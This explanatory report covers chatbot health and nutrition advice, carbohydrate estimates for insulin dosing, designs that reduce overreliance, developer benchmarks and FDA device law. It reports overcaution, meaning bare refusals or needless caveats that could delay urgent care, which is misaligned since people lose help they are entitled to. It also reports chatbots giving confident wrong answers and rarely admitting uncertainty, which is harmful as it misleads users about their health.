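The audit that produced the most alarming headlines tested chatbots' answers and did not study patients. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers, and *BMJ Open* published the results in April 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm, if followed without professional guidance. This definition includes answers that would only waste someone's money.

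About half of the 250 answers were problematic, and 19.6% were highly problematic. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* gives most of the counts by type of question, and the middle column below is calculated from the totals.

| Type of question | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open (asking for a list or explanation) | 51 | 34 | 40 |
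| Closed (usually one correct answer) | 75 | 41 | 9 |
| All | 126 | 75 | 49 |

Highly problematic answers were more common for open questions (32%) than for closed ones (7%). People asking for a meal plan or a list of safe foods are asking an open question, so the higher figure is probably more relevant to them.

Chatbots did worse on nutrition than on the other four subjects. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports an average z-score of +4.35 for nutrition, compared with +3.74 for athletic performance and −2.57 for vaccines, where a higher score means worse answers. These scores compare the subjects with one another and don't give the share of nutrition answers that were bad. The nutrition score is also based on only ten questions, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the gap.

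News reports made some of the figures harder to interpret. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) says that one in five of the wrong answers were dangerous, but the 19.6% is a share of all the answers. Among the problematic answers, the share was about 40%. BMJ Group says that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That would leave only 20 highly problematic answers for the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with BMJ Group's statement that quality did not differ significantly between the five. The 29 probably includes the somewhat problematic answers.

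#### Deliberately difficult questions

Tiller and colleagues wrote the questions in their audit to push the chatbots towards misinformation. One question asked how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, which assumes that it has some. A good answer has to reject that assumption and, for a pregnant woman, also mention listeria. In *When AI gets health questions wrong*, Jeukendrup, a co-author of the audit, defends this approach by arguing that real questions are shaped by fear, headlines and prior beliefs. Such questions do exist, but the audit didn't measure how common they are, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may have overstated the problem.

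The audit included no neutral versions of its questions, so nobody can calculate how much the wording contributed. A study by Draelos and colleagues, cited in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, offers a rough comparison because it used patients' own requests for advice. In that study, 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's were problematic, and between 5% and 13% were unsafe, depending on the model. These rates are lower than the audit's, as one would expect with less slanted questions, but the chatbots, subjects and definitions also differed. Even the lower rates would be worrying if they applied to people whom one wrong answer could seriously harm, though both tests used models that are now well out of date.

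The chatbots refused to answer only two of the 250 questions, one about anabolic steroids and one about alternatives to chemotherapy. Refusal isn't always the best response, but Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the chatbots hardly ever admitted to not knowing something or challenged the question, as they should have done with the one about raw milk.

### Why nobody knows the rate of harm

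A case report like the bromide one, which describes a single injured person, can prove that a kind of harm is possible and explain how it happens, but it can't show how common the harm is. That requires knowing how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm.

An audit has a total, but it counts answers instead of people. To get from bad answers to injuries, one would have to multiply several probabilities:

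harm per question = chance of a bad answer × chance that the person follows it × chance that following it causes injury

The audit estimates only the chance of a bad answer, and only for the questions it tested. Suppose that chance is 19.6%. If 10% of people who get a bad answer follow it and 5% of those are injured, there would be about one injury per 1,000 questions. If 40% follow it and 20% of those are injured, there would be about 16. The rates of following and injury are invented, and the audit is equally consistent with both sets.

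Even that calculation would not show how much harm the chatbot added, because some people would have followed bad advice from elsewhere. The man who ate bromide was already determined to eliminate chloride and might have found the same substitute on a chemistry website. Measuring the added harm requires a comparison group, as in the Oxford trial of chatbots and ordinary searching. However, Ethan Goh of Stanford University notes in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that people may behave differently when the problem is their own.

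Published cases could make injuries from chatbot diet advice look more or less common than they are. Strange and dramatic cases are more likely to reach a journal, a newspaper or a court, which makes them seem more typical than they are. Ordinary harm can go unrecorded, because a doctor who sees a kidney patient with high potassium or a teenager who has stopped growing may never ask where the diet came from. The man with bromide poisoning at first told staff that he took no medicines or supplements, and they learned about ChatGPT only after treatment had cleared his mind. Hospitals could count such cases better by routinely asking patients about chatbots, but to calculate a rate they would also need to know how many similar people had followed a chatbot's diet and stayed well.

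## Which design changes reduce overreliance

Design changes can reduce overreliance by making a chatbot's answers more reliable or by helping people reject the ones that are still wrong. Making people warier of every answer isn't enough, because they will also reject good ones. Designers can change the answer itself, how the app shows it, what the user must do before acting on it, and what the chatbot declines to do.

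### Improving the number

The surest way to improve a carbohydrate estimate is for the chatbot to ask what the food weighs. Portion size is hard to judge from a photo, and chatbots' estimates have been much closer when people typed in the weights. DTN-UK also tells people that details such as food weight make the answers significantly more accurate. However, weighing food takes effort. Few people take a kitchen scale to a restaurant, and many use chatbots because they are quick.

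Once the user supplies a weight, software can look up the carbohydrate per 100 g in a food database and calculate the total. The model then doesn't have to recall or scale a figure, which models often did wrong in the tests of density and weight. The lookup adds a new risk, that the software will match the food to the wrong record. Dry pasta contains about 75 g of carbohydrate per 100 g and cooked pasta about 30 g, so an app that matched 180 g of cooked pasta to the record for dry pasta would report 135 g of carbohydrate instead of 54 g. Showing the name of the record would let the user catch this error.

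An app can also send the same photo several times. The spread of the answers may be more useful than their average because it can show when an estimate is unreliable. If three answers are 55, 70 and 110 g, the app could ask for the food's weight instead of showing a number. Each extra query takes time and money, and this check would have missed the error in Claude's estimates for the cheese sandwich, which hardly varied but were 12 g too low.

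Better instructions to the model are an easy change to make. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* reports a study in which researchers put one invented detail into each of 300 medical queries. Chatbots described nonexistent diseases as if they were real, but a one-line caution in the prompt made this much less common. A similar line could instruct a model to ask how a user estimated a portion before accepting the guess, though nobody seems to have tested this with questions about food.

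### Showing where the number came from

People tend to hear a plain statement as a confident one, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), and friendly, human-like wording can make a chatbot seem more competent than it is. One proposed remedy is to train models to convey their uncertainty accurately, in words or as a score. But models' own confidence scores have been a poor guide to the accuracy of their carbohydrate estimates, so any range given with an estimate should be based on errors that researchers have measured.

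If a chatbot estimates that the pasta lunch contains 60 g of carbohydrate and replies only "60 g", the person in the dosing example injects 6 units and has no assumptions to check. A fuller answer might read: "The lunch probably contains 40 to 80 g of carbohydrate, most likely 60 g. This assumes 180 g of cooked pasta (54 g) and 100 g of tomato sauce (6 g), with no bread or sweet drink. If you can weigh the pasta, that would help, because each 10 g more or less changes the total by 3 g."

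The range comes from Li's test, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimates of a day's carbohydrate mostly fell between 25% below and 47% above the true amount. At those limits, an estimate of 60 g would mean a true value between about 41 g (60 ÷ 1.47) and 80 g (60 ÷ 0.75). The test measured whole days and used photos from before and after eating, so the range for a single photo of one plate is probably wider.

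If the person weighs the pasta and finds only 130 g, the total carbohydrate falls to 45 g and the dose to 4.5 units. Dosing for the original estimate of 60 g would have given them 1.5 units too many, enough to lower their glucose by about 75 mg/dL. Most of the benefit comes from weighing the food, because without a scale the range only tells them that the right dose is between 4 and 8 units. Dosing for 40 g protects them from hypoglycaemia, but if the plate holds 80 g, their glucose could end up about 200 mg/dL above target until they correct it. Many people would probably dose for 60 g anyway.

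Listing the ingredients and assumptions can also increase overreliance. Zhou and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people rely on AI more without helping them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Itemising a pasta lunch could therefore make a wrong total more convincing unless the user can check the items. A user can see that the chatbot missed the garlic bread, but not how much sugar is in the sauce. Links to sources seem to work better. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which sources helped people reject wrong answers but made them less willing to ask follow-up questions.

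### What warnings change

The short warning under a chatbot's text box seems to do little. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to diagnose three ambiguous cases. The students then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen. They switched diagnoses in 15.9% of cases with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one.

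The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The students already ignored most of the advice, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce, and the estimate is so uncertain that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of switching. People without medical training may also react differently.

Some companies have dropped medical disclaimers. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, thinks they may be doing so to win trust and increase use. He may be right about the motive, but if a generic disclaimer changes behaviour so little, users may not lose much protection without it.

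Zhou and colleagues tested much fuller warnings. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five conditions. The 116 people in the baseline group saw only the standard line, "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 read one of four sets of cards, with each card describing one risk and giving an example of a faulty health conversation. The sets described the risks either in general terms or specifically for health, and either with or without an explanation of how language models produce such faults. Everyone then viewed the same five ChatGPT conversations, on prediabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and answered questions about their attitudes.

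The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a standardised difference (*d*) of −0.45. About two-thirds of the baseline group therefore trusted chatbots more than a typical person who read the cards did. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (*d* = −0.26). Explaining the mechanism may have lowered it slightly further, but that difference was not statistically significant.

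People who read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot than people who did not. Their confidence averaged 3.85, compared with 3.97 without the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, people who scored higher on a two-question quiz about language models were more confident after reading the cards than similar people in the baseline group. Those who scored lower lost more trust and gained no confidence, and people who prefer not to think analytically became less confident.

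Lower confidence may not be a bad result for some of these people. In the baseline group, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. If the cards made such people less sure, the cards may have corrected misplaced confidence. The researchers can't tell, because they asked people how confident they felt but didn't check whether they were right.

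The effects also depended on the task. The cards shifted people's preference from chatbots towards ordinary search for medical questions (*d* = −0.29) and for help in living with a condition (−0.30). They made no clear difference for companionship or for lifestyle advice (−0.11), where the example was healthy eating. A warning might therefore have less effect on someone who wants a meal plan than on someone asking about a symptom, though Zhou and colleagues did not test that difference directly.

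The experiment's main limitation is that it measured attitudes, not decisions. Participants did not have to accept or reject an answer, and the questions came soon after the cards, so the effect may fade. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but few mentioned what they would check or how. A warning beside a carbohydrate estimate could include specific checks, such as reading the packet or weighing the pasta.

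### Questions and confirmation steps

A chatbot can ask for missing details before it answers. OpenAI told Healthcare Dive that its newer models are more likely to do this. The extra information should improve the answer, but responding to a chatbot's questions can also make people less careful with the answer they get.

Zheng and colleagues showed this with 180 people and everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Each participant received one correct answer and two that broke a stated requirement, for example with a lock that would arrive in two weeks when the deadline was one week. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences.

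| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood but were no better at telling good answers from bad. They accepted both correct and wrong answers more often, by almost the same amount, so the gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed (22 points without questions and 24 with them). They were also less likely to point out an error in a part of the answer they had been asked about (23%) than in other parts (37%).

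Some of the increase in accepted errors may be harmless. When the system asked no questions, it chose between the options at random, so some participants probably rejected an answer because they wanted something else. Participants named the actual fault in 38% of wrong answers without questions and 30% with them, a drop small enough that it could be chance.

Even if the figures are taken at face value, a chatbot's questions can still reduce the share of answers that are both wrong and accepted. That share is the error rate multiplied by the acceptance rate for wrong answers. Since 39 ÷ 52 = 0.75, questions reduce it if they eliminate more than a quarter of the errors. Asking for the weight of the pasta probably eliminates that many, but asking whether the user prefers a short or a detailed reply does not.

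A confirmation step comes after the answer, and pressing a "confirm" button may quickly become a habit. In the trial of insulin calculators described earlier, participants accepted 93.5% of the standard calculator's meal doses. Some of the research that Zhou and colleagues review supports cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. Cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance, but Zheng and colleagues note that people rate such measures less favourably. An app could, for example, ask for the user's own carbohydrate estimate first and flag a difference of more than 10 g from the chatbot's. A figure from a packet or a scale is a better check, because comparing estimates would miss any meal that the user and the chatbot misjudge in the same direction.

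### Declining and handing over

Some chatbots already decline to calculate insulin doses, though users who know their ratio can calculate the dose themselves. A refusal is more useful if the chatbot directs the person to their pump's calculator or an authorised dosing app, which applies their own settings. The person should still enter or confirm the carbohydrate figure, because a calculator will accept 74 g for a cheese sandwich that contains 40 g of carbohydrate.

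Plausibility limits can catch some of these errors. A ceiling of 200 g of carbohydrate per plate would have stopped the 484 g estimate for paella but not the 74 g estimate for the sandwich. A narrower limit, such as 10 to 25 g for a slice of bread, would catch the sandwich error, since 74 g means 37 g per slice. It would miss the 28 g underestimate, because 14 g is normal for a thin slice. Tighter limits also block more correct answers, and people who see too many false alarms tend to ignore them.

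#### The DTN-UK statement

Tim Street, who ran the test of 13 meal photos, wrote DTN-UK's January 2026 statement as a committee member and "expert by experience" (someone who has lived with a condition). He accepts using general-purpose chatbots for first carbohydrate estimates and for finding patterns in glucose data, but not for insulin doses. He is cautious partly because their estimates vary widely, they can misread glucose data, and they occasionally give dangerous advice, such as telling people to freeze insulin, which ruins it.

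Street proposes nine policy points. He wants people to learn that a chatbot may fill in missing information to keep a conversation going, and so can give wrong answers that sound confident. He says they should check its answers against reliable real-world data and give it specifics, such as food weights and the period their glucose data covers. They should also carefully review any change it suggests to doses, background insulin or pump settings. Street warns against relying on AI for urgent decisions, especially insulin adjustments, and against using it in place of regular contact with a diabetes team.

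This advice is sensible but leaves the hardest work to the user. Street asks for a "sense check" of suggested settings without explaining who should do it or how, and the people best able to do it are those who least need the suggestions. He also sets no limit for an acceptable carbohydrate error. His nine points all cover what users and clinicians should know or do, and he doesn't ask developers to change their products.

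#### Preparing for an appointment

A chatbot can also support a clinician's care by helping the patient prepare for the visit. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Google compared a plain chatbot with an agent that gathers background, explains what to expect, answers general health questions, suggests topics to raise and writes a summary. Both used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in their hidden instructions. The agent's mistakes, such as suggesting a poor question, are less likely to cause harm because the doctor can correct them before they affect treatment.

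The analysis covered 866 conversations with 802 people, and about one in eight conversations concerned diabetes or another metabolic condition. Three primary care clinicians, who did not know how Google had designed the study, reviewed 272 completed conversations. Patients filled in surveys after 460 conversations.

| | Plain chatbot | Guided agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rated every step comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
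| Clinicians rated every step safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Patients felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |

All of these differences except the one for safety are statistically significant. The patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians', so a patient's feeling of being well prepared is not good evidence that the preparation was sound.

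The evidence about the appointments themselves is less clear. Only 59 people reported two weeks later that they had seen a clinician, and about 70% in each group had used the topics they prepared. The clinicians' ratings may also be too favourable, since 42% of conversations ended early and the clinicians reviewed only completed ones. Google funded the study, and its employees ran it. They told the plain chatbot not to give medical advice, so the study compares two kinds of preparation and can't show whether preparing people is safer than answering their questions directly.

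### What developers promise and how they test it

OpenAI describes Health in ChatGPT as "supporting, not replacing" professional care. It offers the feature for understanding lab results, preparing for appointments and allowing for a dietary restriction, and tells users to verify important information. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before it uses connected medical records. This protects privacy but does not check whether the answer is correct. OpenAI also warns that records may still list a medicine the user has stopped taking, which could easily happen when someone changes insulin.

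Anthropic designed Claude to include disclaimers suited to the context and to acknowledge uncertainty, according to The Hacker News (2026). Its usage policy requires a qualified professional to review outputs in high-risk health uses before anyone finalises them. A person deciding what to eat before a run rarely has a professional to do this. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* notes that neither company has clinicians reviewing answers in real time, and that personal data and long conversations may lead people to trust these products more than older health websites. Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues scrutinised tailored answers less, which makes this greater trust more plausible.

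HealthBench, OpenAI's best-known test, consists of 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 scoring criteria written by physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. An answer earns points for each criterion it meets, such as recommending urgent care when the case calls for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the original test is approaching a noise ceiling, where differences in score no longer reliably reflect differences in quality. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 on it, only 1.3 points more than the previous model.

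OpenAI now prefers HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' tasks. About a third of its examples come from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses in the models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 64.7. Longer answers can earn more points, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered Astra's score from 68.2.

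OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also reports a comparison with doctors, on more typical questions. A panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other physicians and found the model less likely to miss warning signs or fail to ask for context. OpenAI adds that the share of health responses with a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It gives no starting rate, so the share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. With billions of health messages a week, even the lower rate would leave millions of responses with a possible problem, and people may check less as errors become rarer.

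OpenAI applies stricter limits on eating disorder content for users it believes to be under 18. These limits could help teenagers who ask for extreme diets, provided the system judges their age correctly. Eating disorder content is also one of the areas in which GPT-6 Astra improved most on its predecessor.

These are serious tests, and the results suggest that the answers are improving, but they don't measure what people do with those answers. The HealthBench scores also don't separate out carbohydrate estimates or insulin questions, and the newest version tests tasks done for clinicians, who can spot mistakes better than most patients can.

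### Whether caution pushes people to worse sources

Refusals and warnings help only if people then turn to something better. Zhou and colleagues cite research suggesting that lower trust can lead people to avoid a system entirely. Their cards moved people towards ordinary search, which they defined to include Reddit and YouTube along with official health websites. OpenAI also treats excessive caution as a fault, and reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add needless caveats.

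The objection to refusing is strong for carbohydrate estimates. Someone in a restaurant who gets a refusal will probably guess, and people's guesses are often as far off as a chatbot's. A range with a practical check is more useful to them. The objection is weaker for insulin doses, because most people who count carbohydrates have a ratio from their clinic and many have a calculator. A newly diagnosed person may have neither, so the chatbot should decline to give a dose and tell them how to reach their diabetes team.

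When a user asks about symptoms, the effect of a refusal depends on what the chatbot refuses to do. If someone with type 1 diabetes is vomiting and asks whether it can wait until morning, a bare refusal to discuss medical matters could delay their treatment by hours. A chatbot that declines to reassure them, and tells them to check their ketones now or go to hospital if they can't, directs them to a better source.

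## Medical device law, liability and proposed rules

Developers adopt most chatbot safeguards voluntarily and are free to drop them. The law requires them to prove that a product is safe and effective mainly when it is a medical device. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers it. For example, a probe thermometer is a medical device if it is sold for detecting fevers, but not if it is sold for roasting beef.

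In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device partly as an article intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and software can meet this definition. A language model has no medical purpose in itself, so the FDA considers what each function of the finished product is intended to do.

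### The same lunch in four products

Suppose a calorie diary estimates that a plate of pasta contains 60 g of carbohydrate. The diary's maker sells it to people who want to eat well or keep a healthy weight, so in the US it is not a medical device. If the maker began advertising it for setting insulin doses, the diary would have a medical intended use, even if its code stayed the same.

A dedicated insulin calculator turns the 60 g into a dose of 6 units for someone whose carbohydrate ratio is 10 g per unit. Its maker sells it for treating diabetes, so it is a device and normally needs the FDA's permission before going on sale. The maker usually gets permission by showing that the calculator is as safe and effective as a similar product already on the market. However, nobody reviews the source of the 60 g. If a chatbot supplied that figure and the plate holds only 40 g, an authorised calculator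 that works correctly will recommend 2 units too many.

A general-purpose chatbot can also answer "6 units" if someone types in their insulin-to-carb ratio. The user's purpose is medical, but the legal test is the maker's intended purpose, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots for dosing insulin. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots fall outside the FDA's purview.

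Products that read medical records, such as ChatGPT Health, are the hardest to classify. OpenAI offered it to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, but stated that it was not for diagnosis or treatment. Such a product might suggest a lunch with less potassium to someone whose records show kidney disease. OpenAI could describe this as supporting medical care, while a critic could reasonably call it part of the treatment.

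### What US law exempts

In 2016, Congress removed some wellness software from the definition of a device. The exclusion covers software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), the FDA also chooses not to enforce device requirements for products that link a healthy lifestyle to a lower risk or impact of certain chronic diseases, though these may legally be devices. This policy is called enforcement discretion. In either case, the product must be low risk.

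An app that encourages people to eat more vegetables falls under the exclusion. One that says healthy eating may help people live well with type 2 diabetes probably falls under enforcement discretion. An app sold for calculating insulin doses qualifies for neither, because it is used to treat a disease and a wrong dose can injure someone.

On 6 January 2026, the FDA updated its wellness guidance to cover wearables that estimate body measurements, including blood glucose, without piercing the skin. According to the Congressional Research Service, such a product can count as general wellness only if it meets four further conditions:

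- Its maker does not intend it to diagnose, prevent or treat a disease.
- It does not replace a device that the FDA has authorised.
- Its claims, functions and outputs do not prompt or guide a specific clinical action.
- It does not show values that mimic clinical ones unless the maker has validated them.

Under the update's looser conditions for wellness devices, a watch could probably show that someone's glucose tends to rise after large lunches and suggest a walk. A specific reading, such as 162 mg/dL, would need validation, and a watch that prompted the user to inject insulin would fall outside the policy.

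The guidance does not specifically address AI, which leaves room for argument about chatbots. In 2024, Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The feature analyses users' data and gives personalised wellness recommendations, and Dexcom told MedTech Dive that it did not need a submission to the FDA. The company sells these sensors to adults who don't use insulin, so a poor suggestion about lunch has less potential for harm. The same suggestion would be harder to defend as wellness advice if the users took insulin.

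#### Decision support for professionals

Congress also excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

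A chatbot intended to give patients individual treatment advice fails the third condition, however well it explains its recommendations, and so cannot use this exclusion. The exclusion depends on users having enough training to notice a bad recommendation, which most patients lack, as the tests of laypeople's judgment showed.

In its second guidance of 6 January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to software for clinicians. It had previously expected such software to offer a list of options, but it now uses enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. A program that recommends one insulin adjustment to a doctor might qualify, but the same program sold directly to patients would not.

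An app that openly offers insulin doses to patients must meet FDA requirements. These exemptions let a chatbot that makes no such offer give doses on request without meeting them.

### Whether ChatGPT Health is a medical device

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* argues that the FDA already has the authority to close this gap. Quincy Martin, a student fellow at the Harvard centre, and Alex Peile, a law student, wrote the essay. They start from the uncontroversial premise that, under the statute, the FDA has jurisdiction over any product that meets the definition of a device, whatever its maker calls it.

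Martin and Peile add that one medical function is enough to bring a product under device regulation. ChatGPT Health might plan dinners, which is wellness, and also suggest what is causing someone's numb toes, which is closer to diagnosis. Martin and Peile are right that offering meal plans would not exempt the suggestions about symptoms. But the FDA regulates software by function, so it would not gain authority over every answer ChatGPT gives about food.

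Their next premise is that a maker's disclaimer does not settle a product's intended use. The FDA can consider any relevant evidence, including the product's design, the circumstances of its sale and the maker's knowledge of how people use it. This premise is also sound, since otherwise a company could sell an untested glucose meter by calling it a novelty. However, under a rule revised in 2021, the FDA does not treat a company that sells an authorised device as intending an unapproved use merely because it knows that clinicians use the device that way. The rule does not directly protect OpenAI, because ChatGPT is not an authorised device, but it suggests that the FDA would want more evidence than OpenAI's knowledge of what its users ask.

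As evidence, Martin and Peile argue in the essay's last premise that OpenAI knows people will use the product to avoid paying for a doctor's visit and has not built in restrictions that would stop them. They treat the missing restrictions as a deliberate part of the design and conclude that symptom-based diagnosis is an intended use.

This is the weakest premise. Search engines don't stop people from looking up symptoms either, and few people would call a search engine a medical device. The essay also understates OpenAI's safeguards, which include testing health answers against physicians' criteria. Its claim that chatbots give misleading medical advice almost half the time appears to refer to an audit that used deliberately difficult questions. Other advocates cite the triage test of ChatGPT Health, but a product's error rate doesn't show what its maker intended it to do.

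OpenAI's conduct is better evidence for the conclusion. The company promoted the story of the Indonesian family whom ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke, which comes close to advertising the chatbot for recognising emergencies. Its HealthBench test also awards points for recommending urgent care when a case calls for it. A regulator could use both to argue that OpenAI wants people to rely on ChatGPT for triage. But treating safety tests as proof of medical intent would favour developers that never check how their chatbots handle emergencies.

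The argument in OpenAI's defense is that a general tool sold with a clear disclaimer has no medical intended use. People use ChatGPT to write cover letters, plan holidays and interpret lab results, much as they use a search engine or an encyclopedia. If foreseeable medical use were enough to make a product a medical device, the FDA would also have to regulate search engines, encyclopedias and the spreadsheets people use to calculate their insulin doses. OpenAI strengthened this argument in July 2026, when it stopped separating health conversations from the rest of ChatGPT.

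The reply is convincing for an ordinary chatbot that someone happens to ask about pasta, but less so for a feature with "Health" in its name that explains a user's own test results. A disclaimer about diagnosis means little if the product then tells the user which disease best fits their symptoms. The FDA has not acted on the essay's theory, so the outcome depends on how broadly the agency reads intent and whether the courts agree.

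### The FDA's two axes

On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI in medical devices. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not change policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

The paper rates risk by how independently a product acts and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone how to adjust their basal insulin ranks high, even though the product only provides information.

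The FDA gives no example about counting carbohydrates, but its reasoning suggests how it would classify a chatbot's estimate. The table uses a hypothetical case in which the chatbot estimates 60 g of carbohydrate for a plate that holds 40 g.

| What the product does | Independence | Consequence of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Tells someone keeping a food diary "about 60 g" | Gives information | Limited: one wrong entry |
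| Tells someone about to inject insulin "about 60 g" | Gives information that leads almost directly to an action | Potentially severe: 2 extra units |
| Tells that person "60 g, so take 6 units" | Directs an action | Potentially severe: 2 extra units |
| Sends 60 g to a pump that doses without confirmation | Acts alone | Potentially severe, with no chance to catch the error |

For the person in the earlier dosing example, 2 extra units would lower glucose by about 100 mg/dL. The first two replies are identical, so their wording cannot determine the risk. A chatbot often doesn't know which of the two people it is talking to, although it may if the user has connected medical records or mentioned diabetes in an earlier conversation.

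Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA considers an answer more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA is right about that, because someone about to eat lunch will rarely call a doctor first.

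A conversation can also move gradually from food information to a specific insulin dose. Someone might ask how much carbohydrate is in their pasta, then mention their insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio, then ask whether 6 units sounds right. The FDA is considering whether products for patients carry more risk because patients are less able to judge an answer, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

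#### Whether the paper covers general chatbots

The FDA's discussion paper applies only to functions that already meet the definition of a medical device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticises it for not helping developers decide which functions those are. An insulin answer from ChatGPT would be high risk on the paper's axes, but that would not bring ChatGPT under the FDA's control.

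Accounts differ on whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, points to UpDoc, a language-model product that the FDA cleared in December 2025 for a narrow task under a clinician's supervision. Both may be right. According to Innolitics, UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines what happens, so the FDA may not class UpDoc as a generative AI device. The same design would suit insulin dosing, with a chatbot collecting the details and ordinary code calculating the dose.

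#### How the FDA might test such products

The FDA suggests testing these products somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with a broad set of exams followed by a check in realistic conditions. Innolitics lists ten areas for the exams, including dosing calculations, handling of implausible values, unwarranted confidence, and consistency when someone repeats or rephrases a question.

Testing carbohydrate estimates for consistency alone would not be enough, because Claude's answer for the cheese sandwich was consistent but wrong. The FDA also wants companies to test the finished product, whereas the researchers who repeated the ChatGPT Health triage test tested the underlying model.

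The choice of comparison could decide whether a product passes. When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. That may be reasonable for advice about a rash, but it would be a poor standard for carbohydrate estimates, because researchers can measure the carbohydrate in a meal. GPT-4o would have passed a comparison with the nutritionists who worked from memory, even though its estimates were off by more than 7.5 g for about four meals in ten.

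The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a model that will soon change. The firm sells help with monitoring, but its argument is good because developers update chatbots far more often than researchers can repeat a trial.

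However, monitoring works only if the company can detect the harm. OpenAI can see that ChatGPT estimated 60 g of carbohydrate in a meal, but not that the meal contained 40 g or that the user's glucose fell two hours later. A product connected to a glucose sensor could detect the fall, but exercise or a poorly set insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio might also have caused it. Monitoring would therefore need regular tests with weighed meals as well as data from users.

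### What doctors, businesses and patients want

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association called for oversight that reflects each product's risk and protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Almost everyone involved could accept that principle, so the dispute is mainly about which products count as risky.

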